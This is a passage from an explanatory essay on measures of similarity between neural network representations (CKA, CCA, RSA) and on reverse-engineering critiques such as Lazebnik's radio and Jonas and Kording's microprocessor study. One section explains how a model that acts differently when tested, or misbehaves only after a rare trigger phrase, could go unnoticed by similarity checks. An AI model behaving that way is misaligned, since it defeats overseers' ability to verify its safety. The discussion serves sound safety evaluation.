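Linear regression here means predicting one layer's units from the other's and measuring how much of the variance the predictions explain. The researchers also tried versions of CKA with a kernel that can emphasise small distances. These scored between 80.6 and 99.3 per cent on the image classifier, depending on a setting that the user has to choose.

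For the image classifier, CKA did far better than the other measures. The weighted version of CCA did no better than guessing, scoring 11.1 per cent, exactly what a measure would score by always picking the same layer. This is probably because there were too few inputs for the number of units, since the early layers of an image network have thousands of units when each position in the image counts separately.

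The transformer results seem to confirm this. The researchers tested the transformers on 75,804 tokens, many more than a layer has units, and every measure did much better than guessing. Linear CKA lost its advantage. Where it did worst, it scored 73.6 per cent, while the two versions of CCA scored 90.9 and 95.2. CKA's reputation for reliability therefore comes largely from results on image networks rather than transformers.

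The test also assumes that layers in the same position do the same job in every copy. This is plausible for networks with identical designs, but it means the result depends on a hypothesis about training as well as on the measures. A second check avoided this assumption. In an image classifier eight times as deep as the standard one, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last layer. Kornblith and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, and its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that the later layers added almost nothing.

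## What does a high similarity score leave unknown?

CKA was good at finding the same layer in two copies of an image classifier. That success doesn't show whether two layers with a high score can do the same things, which is usually what a researcher wants to know. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed the more direct standard that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and not to other changes.

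### A large loss of ability, a small change in score

Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, starting with the weakest. As they did so, they used CKA to compare the reduced layer with the original and trained a linear probe on the reduced layer to classify the sentiment of sentences. They counted a difference as detectable if it exceeded the typical difference between copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. CKA detected no difference until they had deleted 97 per cent of the components, by which point the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent (guessing would give 50).

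A few high-variance directions dominate CKA. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units with variances of 100 and 1. Deleting the second unit lowers the layer's CKA with the original from 1 to 0.99995. If only that unit carried the sentiment of a sentence, the layer has lost all of that information.

Ding and colleagues had more success with an older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance. It rotates one set of responses to fit the other as closely as possible and adds up the squared distances that remain. In the two-unit example, the result is about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 2. That is small, but as a share of the scale it is about 100 times the change in CKA. In BERT, the Procrustes distance detected the damage when the probe's accuracy was 70 per cent. Projection-weighted CCA detected it at 75 per cent, but was too sensitive to random starting points. It gave a greater distance between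 layer 7 of one copy and layer 7 of another than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same copy.

The researchers then checked whether representations that were further from the best-performing one also performed worse. The table gives the rank correlations for language models, where 1 would be perfect:

| What varied | Ability tested | Procrustes | CKA | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
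| Starting point and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Starting point and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning run | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The last three rows concern inputs unlike the training data. The misleading pairs are sentences that share words, although one does not follow from the other. The accuracy of 100 fine-tuned models on these pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent, and all three measures reflected some of that variation even though they were computed only on ordinary sentences. But in the last two rows, the scores barely helped predict which models would fail.

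### Changing the score but not the answers

CKA can also change a lot when a network's answers do not. Suppose a layer's responses to 10,000 inputs are spread evenly around a circle, and a copy of the layer is identical except for one response. As that response moves far outside the circle, CKA between the two layers falls towards 0.00014, because its entries in the similarity matrix become so large that the other 9,999 responses barely affect the score.

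In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result and tested it on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They shifted the last-layer responses to one class of images in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA between the original and shifted responses soon dropped to almost zero, although the same linear classifier was still more than 90 per cent accurate on both sets. Shifting the response to a single image also lowered the score, but the shift had to be much larger.

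They then retrained a network to preserve its outputs while pushing the CKA scores between its layers toward values they chose. Accuracy was 85.9 per cent originally, 85.5 per cent after they made all the layers score as similar, and 85.4 per cent after they made them score as different. They also made the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree and a goblin, and accuracy never fell below 85.3 per cent. In the network whose layers scored as more similar, they found that training had moved part of one class far away from everything else. Two layers that place the same few inputs far from the rest will get a high score almost regardless of how they arrange the others.

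Davari and colleagues accept that many uses of CKA never involve such changes, but dominant inputs also occur naturally. A 2022 study they cite, by Nguyen and colleagues, traced the high similarity between later layers of large networks to a few images with shared characteristics. Davari and colleagues advise particular caution with models whose training procedure is unknown, such as those downloaded from the internet.

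### Different features, same distances

RSA compares distances between responses, so it doesn't directly show which properties of the inputs produced those distances. Suppose one system represents only how shiny an object is and another represents only its shape. Light bulbs and balloons are both shiny and round, and dogs are neither. The two systems produce similar distances for these objects, so RSA gives them a high score.

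In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) built an extreme case with two image classifiers. They trained the first normally. For the second, they added to every training image a single coloured pixel whose position revealed the category. They chose the ten positions so that categories the first network represented similarly had pixels close together. The second network learned to rely entirely on the pixel, classifying perfectly with it and close to chance without it. Yet on images with the pixel, the RSA score between these two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks.

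The score was much lower when the pixel positions did not match the first network's distances or when the researchers tested the matched network on images without those pixels. So the same pair of networks can look alike or different depending on the test images. The researchers repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. A network that relied on a small patch in each image matched the monkeys' responses as well as one trained on natural photographs.

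The pixels in these experiments were placed deliberately, but Dujmović and colleagues argue that natural categories have a similar structure. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from ships in all three, so networks that use different properties may still produce similar distances. The experiments show that a high score can't rule this out, but they don't show how often it explains published scores.

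### How function and representation come apart

Even with perfect measurements and unlimited inputs, similar representations need not mean similar functions. Consider three small linear networks that receive the brightness of a left pixel, *l*, and a right pixel, *r*, which vary independently and by the same amount:

| Network | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | *l* and 0 | *l* |
| B | *l* and 10*r* | *l* |
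| C | *l* and 10*r* | *r* |

Networks B and C have a centered kernel alignment (CKA) of 1 between their hidden layers but compute different functions, because the next layer uses different units in each network. Networks A and B compute the same function, even though the CKA between their hidden layers is only 0.01.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every solution of this kind for linear networks with one hidden layer. A network with weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ turns an input *x* into the output *W*₂*W*₁*x*. Replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, for any invertible matrix *Q*, transforms the hidden layer but leaves the output unchanged. The hidden layer can also carry information that doesn't affect the output, as in B. This leaves so much freedom that the researchers could arrange one network's hidden responses in the shape of an elephant.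 They then reshaped a nonlinear digit classifier's responses to 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training image.

Trained networks often have sensible representations, although neither accuracy on new data nor resistance to input noise requires them, since A and B respond identically to any input. Noise in the weights does favour A. If the weight from B's second hidden unit to the output drifts from 0 to 0.1, the output becomes *l* + *r*, while the same drift in A has no effect. Braun and colleagues proved that the linear networks most robust to weight noise all have the same similarity matrix for a given task. For these networks, RSA is a reliable guide to function. The proof doesn't show that training finds such networks, but ordinary training often favours small weights, so real networks may be more like A than B.

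Real training still produces uneven representations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to compute two properties of its input, one simple (linear) and one complex (highly nonlinear). It computed both perfectly on new data, but in its last hidden layer the simple property explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the complex one only about 5 per cent. Its RSA scores were very high when compared with a network trained on the simple property alone and very low when compared with one trained on the complex property alone.

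Part of the reason is that networks learn simple properties first. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained the complex property first. A complex property can also have several incompatible representations. To compute XOR, one network might detect "*a* without *b*" and "*b* without *a*", so its hidden layer doesn't distinguish "both" from "neither". Another might count how many of the two are present and detect "both", so its hidden layer doesn't distinguish *a* alone from *b* alone. The group's earlier paper, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), reports that two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even looked less like each other than like a network that computed only simple linear features.

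### Are models converging?

The scores are still useful. The simple features that dominate them affect behaviour, and a high score is evidence that two networks share some of these features. Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to match layers across networks of different designs. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) adds CKA to the training objective of a language model that stores its numbers at lower precision, to keep all 52 of its blocks close to those of the original model.

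A more ambitious use of similarity scores is to test whether all good models end up with the same representations. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis" that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for convergence. Learning systems may face real constraints that push them towards the same solutions, or they may agree mainly on the easiest features, which dominate the scores whether or not they matter most.

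Later work partly supports the idea of shared constraints, but only under certain conditions. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) predicts strong alignment for minimal solutions to hard tasks, which fits the result that robust linear networks agree. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) finds that the training objective has more influence than model design or size on whether models that look alike on one dataset also look alike on another. However, in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), image classifiers with higher accuracy on ImageNet matched brain recordings less well.

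A more convincing test of convergence would check whether models also agree on complex features that account for little variance. Sparse autoencoders might help, because researchers can use them to match features one at a time, as Bricken's group did with two one-layer models. A match shows which feature the models share, but a missing match is harder to interpret, since some features fail to reappear even when researchers retrain an autoencoder on the same model.

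### A trusted model and a new one

Suppose a safety researcher runs 10,000 ordinary prompts through a trusted model and a new one and finds a CKA of 0.98 between their middle layers. She can conclude that the strongest distinctions among these prompts have much the same arrangement in both layers. This might help her choose where in the new model to try a probe built for the trusted one.

She can't conclude that the new model is safe because the old one was. A direction that tracks whether the model is being tested could account for so little variance that it barely affects the score. If the new model misbehaves only after a rare trigger phrase, and none of her prompts contains it, the score can't reflect that misbehaviour. She would also have little basis for predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, given the low correlations in the BERT experiments. If the developer used CKA as a training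 objective, a high score is partly a result of that training and is no longer independent evidence. A low score wouldn't prove danger either, because a few unusual responses could have caused it.

A similar problem arises when researchers try to make a model forget something. *POUR* (2025), which proposes a method for this, defends CKA as stable because mild distortions barely change it. This stability is useful for ignoring random differences between training runs, but it also means that traces of the forgotten material could survive unnoticed in weak directions.

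### Better tests

Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together. With too few inputs, standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data, so *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a corrected version. But Lampinen and colleagues doubt that new measures alone will solve the problem of weak features. Most measures depend on variance in some way, and one that ignored variance would give noise as much weight as signal.

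When stimuli confound two features, researchers can change the stimuli so that the features vary separately. For example, if two networks seem to share a representation of shape, researchers can vary shape independently of texture and check whether the similarity remains. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmović et al., 2024) recommends experiments of this kind.

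Researchers can also test the measures on cases with known answers. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) simulates behaviour from one model at a time, then checks whether the scoring method identifies the model that produced it. Even with millions of simulated judgements, the method identified the right model less than 80 per cent of the time. Ding and colleagues suggest similar checks for other interpretability tools, using models with planted backdoors.

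Model stitching tests function more directly. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, usually through a small trained layer, and check whether the combined network still performs the task. *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) used both methods on a network that had learned new classes, and found only minor changes in the later layers with CKA but severe damage with stitching. Successful stitching shows that the later layers can use the early layers' output, though the two networks may have computed their representations in different ways.

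Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to test whether two models share a mechanism without describing it. They make variants of each model by altering components outside the circuit for a task, which should leave the mechanism intact. They then check whether a variant's representations are closer to those of its original than to those of the other model. The models score 0 if this is always true and 1 if it is true only about half the time, which means the test can't tell them apart. The test still uses representational similarity, but the variants show how much difference to expect between models with the same mechanism.

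To check it, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 transformers for each. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Models with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. They then tested two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on working out who receives an object in a sentence. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, though two of the Pythia models looked unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

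This comes much closer than CKA to what a safety researcher needs, but each result covers only one task. The language-model test also relied on circuits that other researchers had found. If they were wrong about which components matter, the test could use the wrong variants and produce a misleading score.

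## What did the radio and the microprocessor show about reverse engineering?

Sun and Toneva could check their test because they had written the algorithms it was supposed to tell apart. Two well-known critiques of biology also try out methods where the answer is known. In 2002, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined his colleagues studying a radio. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording ran neuroscience's standard analyses on a simulated computer chip. Engineers understand both devices completely, so anyone can judge how much the methods would uncover.

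### A radio that biologists can't repair

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) observed that researchers in his field were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, yet seemed to understand it less as the facts accumulated. He suspected a flaw in how biologists approach problems. A mathematics teacher had once advised him to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, so he chose a broken transistor radio. It had about a hundred components, roughly the number of molecules in a reasonably complex cell signalling pathway.

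His imaginary biologists know only that the box should play music. They buy a large supply of identical working radios, open them and sort the parts into families by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles, and see which radios stop playing. One researcher finds that the radio goes silent without a certain wire. The wire leads to a long extendable object, which the field names the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere shows that the radio can play without this object but needs a graphite one, which becomes the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which object the radio needs, and the field names this switch the Undoubtedly Most Important Component.

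The two objects are presumably aerials for different kinds of broadcast. Each experiment in the story gives a correct result, since each aerial is necessary when the switch is set to its kind of broadcast. But the biologists never learn that the radio receives waves, and they waste years ranking parts whose importance depends on the switch.

Lazebnik then asks whether this information would help them repair the radio. It might, if a component that is red in working radios is black and smells burnt in the broken one. But the radio may be silent because several adjustable components are set wrong. These look normal and are connected correctly, so a complete catalogue of parts and wires would not reveal the fault.

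### The engineer's language

Lazebnik thinks a trained repairman could fix the radio because engineers have a better language. Biologists typically draw the protein they study in the middle of a diagram and connect it to everything else with arrows. They write that a balance between two groups of proteins "appears to control" whether a cell lives, which predicts very little. An engineer's circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives the value of each component, so other engineers can read it, recognise familiar modules such as amplifiers, and calculate what the circuit will do.

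A simple tuning circuit shows what the numbers add. It consists of a coil and a capacitor, and responds best at the frequency

*f* = 1 / (2π√(*LC*)),

where *L* is the coil's inductance and *C* the capacitance. With 250 microhenries and 100 picofarads, *f* is about 1,007 kilohertz. If someone turns the capacitor to 120 picofarads, *f* drops to about 919 kilohertz and a station at 1,007 disappears. Nothing has broken, and the formula tells an engineer which way to turn the knob.

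Lazebnik expected biologists to object that cells are too complex to describe formally. He replied that an approach that fails on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complex one. He also thought that systems seem complex partly because we don't understand them, since the inside of a radio would overwhelm most biologists but not an engineer. Some might object that cells are fundamentally different from machines, but he pointed out that people once thought only living things could make organic chemicals, until a chemist synthesised urea. Others might say that biologists don't yet know enough to describe cells formally, but Lazebnik thought a formal description would show them what they still needed to measure.

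Lazebnik's comparison isn't quite fair, because besides a notation, the engineer has a theory of how circuits work and knows what radios are for, while the biologists start with neither. Giving them her symbols without her theory would not help much. The comparison is also a thought experiment, so it illustrates Lazebnik's view of biology but isn't evidence for it.

His test of understanding has lasted better than his diagnosis. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) turned "can you fix it?" into a formal requirement. The paper models a circuit as a network of nodes, each computing a function at every time step. An intervention changes one node's function at one time step. To show they have reverse engineered the circuit, researchers must produce a short program that takes a description of a desired behaviour and returns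 a smallest set of interventions that would achieve it.

The definition needs both restrictions. If the program could be any length, it could simulate the whole circuit and search for interventions by brute force. If the interventions could be any size, researchers could replace the circuit with one that behaves as desired without knowing how the original worked. The definition also requires more than one lucky repair, so a biologist could not meet it by replacing the burnt component without understanding the radio.

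Gurushankar and Grover proved that, under certain assumptions, this problem is undecidable, so no single procedure can solve it for every possible circuit. Their proof relies on Rice's theorem, under which no program can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The result doesn't rule out understanding particular circuits, which is what a biologist wants to do. They also work through several simple systems that do meet the definition, including a toy version of the brain's reward network.

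### A chip in the role of the brain

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* is an earlier thought experiment about neuroscientists studying a computer. In it, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with display problems have damage to the video card. Jonas and Kording (2017) put the idea into practice in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by studying a real processor, the MOS 6502. It dates from the 1970s and ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console.

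A group of enthusiasts called Visual6502 had dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections of 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches). The group inferred another 1,018 of a simpler kind from the layout. Their simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow and had no joystick. The chip only started each game and ran for ten simulated seconds.

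Electrical engineering students learn a good way to explain such a chip. The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. An instruction might be to add the contents of two registers, which each store a single byte. The decoder then sends control signals that connect these registers to the adder in the arithmetic unit. This adder is made of one-bit adders. Without a carry from the previous column, a one-bit adder outputs the XOR of its two bits and carries 1 only if both are 1, so adding 1 and 1 gives 10, which is 2 in binary. One-bit adders are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether neuroscience's methods would lead towards this hierarchy.

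### What the analyses found

Jonas and Kording began with the chip's wiring. They had earlier published an algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections, and had tried it on the part of the chip that holds three of its registers. It found one group of transistors that store information in time with the chip's clock, others that mostly serve as inverters (which turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1), and one that connects the registers to a shared data line. These groups are meaningful to an engineer, but their transistors are all physically the same, so the "types" only describe positions in the circuit. Nobody could work out from them that the chip follows instructions.

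The lesion experiment disabled each transistor in turn and tested whether the chip could still draw a game's first picture. Of the transistors, 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two games and 186 for only one, while 1,565 had no effect. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) The 186 implement simple functions, such as adding, that only one of the games needs, so it would be a mistake to conclude, as a neuroscientist might, that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors.

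Suppose one game only adds while it starts up and another only subtracts. Damage to the adding circuit stops the first game, so the circuit looks specific to that game until someone tests a third game that also adds. The lesion results are therefore correct for the three games tested but a poor guide to what each part does. The test was also crude, because a lesion that ruined everything after the first picture would have counted as harmless. Jonas and Kording forced transistors to stay on rather than removing them, and the counts might have been different if they had forced them off.

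Next, Jonas and Kording looked for tuning. They treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and plotted each transistor's activity against the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. A few transistors had strong tuning curves, some with a single peak like those in the visual cortex. None of the five examples they show has a direct role in setting brightness. They suspect that the tuning reflects different stages of the game. For example, if the screen is dark while the chip sets up the game, any transistor active then will seem tuned to dark pixels.

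Correlations between transistors were misleading in another way. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were nearly uncorrelated, yet the transistors were not independent. When Jonas and Kording shuffled the data to make them independent, the number that switched on together had a very different distribution. An XOR gate shows how this is possible. Suppose *A* and *B* are each on half the time, independently, and *C* is on when exactly one of them is on. Any two of the three are uncorrelated. If all three were independent, they would be on together an eighth of the time, but this never happens. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise and strong overall correlations in real neurons and often hope that it reveals how the cells interact, but the chip produces it with very simple interactions.

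Neuroscientists also record local field potentials, the combined electrical activity of many neighbouring cells. Jonas and Kording imitated these by averaging the switching in small regions of the chip. The signals looked rather like brain recordings. Rhythms differed between regions, and the power at each frequency roughly followed a power law, which some neuroscientists interpret as a sign that the brain organises itself to stay near a critical point between order and disorder. That explanation makes little sense for a processor. The rhythms can arise simply because a program repeats its steps, and they reveal little about what those steps are.

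They then used these regional signals to look for causes. Granger causality compares two predictions of a signal *Y*:

*Y*ₜ ≈ Σₖ *a*ₖ*Y*ₜ₋ₖ

*Y*ₜ ≈ Σₖ *a*ₖ*Y*ₜ₋ₖ + Σₖ *b*ₖ*X*ₜ₋ₖ

Granger causality compares two predictions of a signal *Y*, one based only on *Y*'s own past and one that also uses the past of another signal *X*. If the second is more accurate, *X* "Granger-causes" *Y*, although an unrecorded third signal that drives both could produce the same result. The analysis correctly found that the microprocessor's decoder affects the status bits (which record facts such as whether the last result was zero) and that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic. But when the chip ran Donkey Kong, the analysis also found communication between two independent parts of the decoder, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.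 The results were mixed, and a researcher who didn't already know the chip could not have told which of the inferred effects were real.

Finally, they analysed all 3,510 transistors together with non-negative matrix factorization. This method approximates the table of activity as the product of two much smaller tables without negative numbers, so that each transistor's activity is a weighted sum of a few shared patterns. For Space Invaders, they chose six patterns by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results. Two of the six closely followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that sets whether the chip reads from or writes to memory.

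In neuroscience, a match like this often counts as evidence that the brain uses a variable. That conclusion would be correct for the chip, which does use these signals, and this was arguably the most successful of the analyses. But a clock signal only shows when things happen in a processor, not what the processor computes. Jonas and Kording could name the patterns only because they had a list of 25 known signals to compare them with. Neuroscientists have no such list for a brain.

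### What Jonas and Kording concluded

Some readers take the study to show that these methods can't produce understanding. *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020) summarises the study as showing that none of the methods was appropriate for gaining a mechanistic understanding of the chip. A news item in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports the conclusion that "we are far from duplicating the brain with electronics". That doesn't follow, because people can duplicate a system without such analyses. The Visual6502 group had already built a working copy of the chip in software, using photographs and the known behaviour of a transistor.

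Jonas and Kording claim only that current approaches "may fall short" of meaningful understanding however much data researchers collect, and they describe the study as a check on the naive use of standard methods. They mainly argue against the belief that neuroscience is held back mostly by a lack of data. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes a vicious circle in which researchers need better data to test their analysis methods, but need tested methods to know whether the data would be useful. A chip breaks the circle because researchers can collect unlimited data from it and already know how it works. Jonas and Kording don't reject wiring diagrams either, since their simulation depended on one.

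They also list many reasons for caution. Brains are slower than chips and do far more in parallel, a neuron has orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and evolution works differently from a small team of engineers. Starting three games uses only part of what the processor can do. The matrix factorization could find only linear relationships, although transistors interact nonlinearly, and newer methods might do better. Still, they see little reason to expect any of the methods to be more meaningful on brains.

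This last claim is stronger than their evidence. They had no measure of understanding, so "well short of" a satisfying explanation is their own judgement, although it is hard to disagree with. They also ran each analysis more or less separately, whereas neuroscientists use one result to design the next experiment. The study therefore doesn't show how far a determined team could get with a chip by working that way.

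Their suggested remedies fit the narrower reading. Researchers could design experiments that isolate a single computation, develop theories that tell them what to look for, and build analysis methods that search for a hierarchy or combine data from several processors. They could also test every new method on systems with known answers. Slides for a talk on the project even ask *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*

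In their 2017 paper, Jonas and Kording also mention efforts to reverse engineer artificial neural networks. They saw progress on networks that classify images but called more complex ones "completely opaque". People had built these networks and still struggled to understand them, so Jonas and Kording warned that the brain may be at least as hard to understand if it learns by anything like gradient descent, the usual method of training networks.

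### Is a chip a fair substitute?

An article in *The Atlantic*, excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, answers the objection that a brain is not a computer by arguing that the differences should make the chip easier to understand. The chip's small size, single main type of component and lack of randomness do make it easier to understand, but the way it reacts to damage helps less. Disabling a single transistor stopped all three games 44 per cent of the time, and a chip that fails to start gives no further information.

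Damage to a brain can be more informative. Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* cites a 2018 study in which Vladimirov and colleagues recorded nearly all the neurons in the brains of zebrafish larvae as the fish swam against an apparent current. They then destroyed small groups of neurons whose activity followed the swimming. Some lesions made the fish swim less vigorously, as expected, but another, in an area thought important for swimming, made them swim more often. A graded change like this gives researchers something to explain, though it doesn't show what the neurons compute.

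A processor also differs from a brain in where its behaviours come from. Donkey Kong and Space Invaders differ in their programs, which the chip reads from external memory, so we shouldn't expect to find either game in its transistors. A brain's skills depend at least partly on connections that learning has changed. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) makes a related distinction when it asks whether examining processors is the best way to discover the processes that govern behaviour.

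This objection weakens the lesion result in particular, because the chip's design makes it almost inevitable that a researcher will mistakenly infer a "Donkey Kong transistor". But brains have general-purpose parts too. Damage to an area that holds information in memory for a few seconds might ruin one laboratory task and spare another, and a researcher who tested only those two could easily conclude, just as mistakenly, that the area is specific to the first.

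The other analyses depend less on this difference. If an ordinary processor can produce tuning curves, rhythms and a power law as by-products, then finding them in a brain is not enough to show that they matter to what the brain computes. One counterexample is enough to make this point, so the chip doesn't have to resemble a brain closely. But concluding that a method must fail on a brain because it fails on a chip does require the two to be similar in whatever way the method depends on. Jonas and Kording allow that studying tuning may be more justified in brains because brain areas seem more strongly modular, though they add that this could be an illusion.

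### Would better experiments have worked?

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that video games are poor experiments because each one uses many of the chip's functions at once. They suggest that it may become possible to run simpler, custom programs on the chip to separate these functions, but note that neuroscientists can't yet do the equivalent with an animal.

A program that only added pairs of numbers would have made the lesions much more informative. If disabling one transistor made some of the sums wrong by 8, that transistor would probably help to compute the binary digit that represents 8. Repeating this for other transistors could reveal most of the adder's layout.

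Neuroscientists can't achieve this level of control, but they can use more controlled tests than the chip study's three video games. Hubel and Wiesel varied the angle of a bar of light and little else. Li and colleagues learned how mice hold a plan for a movement by comparing the effects of silencing one side of the brain with those of silencing both. The chip study therefore tests a rather passive version of neuroscience, in which researchers record everything and then analyse it. That version was a fair target when large projects were trying to record and map whole brains, but it doesn't represent the field's best experiments.

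Benster suggests a more active approach. Researchers could set the inputs of a single transistor and observe its output, then do the same for logic gates and finally for small circuits such as adders. With the wiring diagram, they could assemble the results into the kind of hierarchy engineers use. This might well work on a chip if the researchers could find where one module ends and the next begins. Benster acknowledges that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has such a hierarchy.

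Another improvement is to disable several parts at once. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, followed up the chip lesions with a very small network that played Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for people. Removing one unit had little effect, but cutting only that unit's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Perhaps without that connection the unit disrupts the rest of the network, which it can't do once it is removed.

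They used the Shapley value, a measure from game theory, to capture such effects. A part's Shapley value is the average drop in performance when that part is removed, taken over many different orders of removing all the parts. Suppose a system scores 100 as long as either of two parts works, so removing just one has no effect. Each part is removed second in half of the orders, and the second removal lowers the score by 100, so each part has a Shapley value of 50. The unit with the connection to itself was the most important in the network by this measure.

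The number of possible combinations doubles with every additional part, so Fakhar and Hilgetag tested a sample of 1,000 orders. Their method would resolve the dispute over the radio's two aerials, but it still produces only a ranking, so they had to study the important unit's connections separately to find out what it did. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* compares single-part and multi-part methods on simulated brain lesions with known answers, the kind of test Jonas and Kording wanted.

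### Knowing what to look for

Jonas and Kording remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known that the chip contained them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that this is the study's main lesson, and that the study lacked a theory of which structures do what, rather than data. The repairman has an advantage over the biologists for much the same reason. Without knowing about binary arithmetic, a researcher will see a circuit that carries a 1 as just another pattern of switching.

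Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, in *Modern Alchemy*, think reverse engineering is the wrong model for studying minds. They describe how the Soviet Union and its allies copied IBM's System/360 computers within about five years. The engineers already knew how computers work, and they had licences, technical documents and the results of industrial espionage. Their machines could run IBM's software, though the insides were often quite different. Brains have no design plans to copy, and Guest and her colleagues conclude that reverse engineering can't make sense of things that nobody engineered.

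The computer example undermines the popular idea, which Jonas and Kording trace to Lazebnik, that researchers understand a brain region when they can replace it with an artificial part that does the same job. The Soviet machines did the same job as IBM's, but anyone who studied them to learn how an IBM computer worked inside could have been badly misled.

The broader conclusion seems too strong. Reverse engineering can't apply to a brain if it means recovering a designer's plans, but neuroscientists usually mean working out what the parts do and how they work together. Physiologists did this for the heart, which nobody designed, although being able to compare it with a pump presumably helped.

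## Does reading out or removing a signal show what a component does?

Researchers usually infer what a part of a brain or artificial network does in one of two ways. They decode information from the part's activity and conclude that the system uses that information, or they disable the part and conclude that it does whatever the system can no longer do. Neuroscientists have found cases where each inference fails, and similar failures occur in artificial networks.

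### Decoding patterns of activity

Multivoxel pattern analysis decodes information from the joint activity of many voxels in a brain scan. Suppose two voxels respond to faces with (3, 1) and to houses with (1, 3). The average response is 2 in both cases, so a researcher who looks only at the region's average finds no difference. A linear classifier instead computes

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*,

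where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two responses. With weights of 1 and −1 and *b* = 0, faces score 2 and houses −2. The researcher fits the weights on some of the scans and tests them on the rest. If the classifier reliably does better than guessing, the category is decodable from the region.

A linear probe applies the same procedure to a network's units instead of voxels. The data are better because activations contain no measurement noise and each unit is a single element, while a voxel contains many neurons. The logic of the inference is still the same.

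*Distributed and overlapping representations of faces and objects in ventral temporal cortex* (Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which people were scanned as they looked at faces, cats, five categories of man-made objects and nonsense pictures. Each category produced a distinct pattern of brain activity. The researchers could still identify the category after they excluded the regions that responded to it most. Even within regions that responded most to one category, the patterns distinguished all the others. The researchers concluded that the representations are widely distributed and overlap. *Combinatorial codes in ventral temporal lobe for object recognition* (Hanson, Matsuka and Haxby, 2004) tested this idea using a small neural network to classify the patterns. The network was right 83 per cent of the time on new data.

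Such results are less clear evidence of how the brain is organised. Cowell and Cottrell, in *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, trained an artificial network on six categories of photographs from an earlier brain-scanning study and applied pattern analysis to one of the network's layers. The results were consistent with both Haxby's study and a 2002 study that had seemed to contradict it, so one system can evidently produce both sets of findings.

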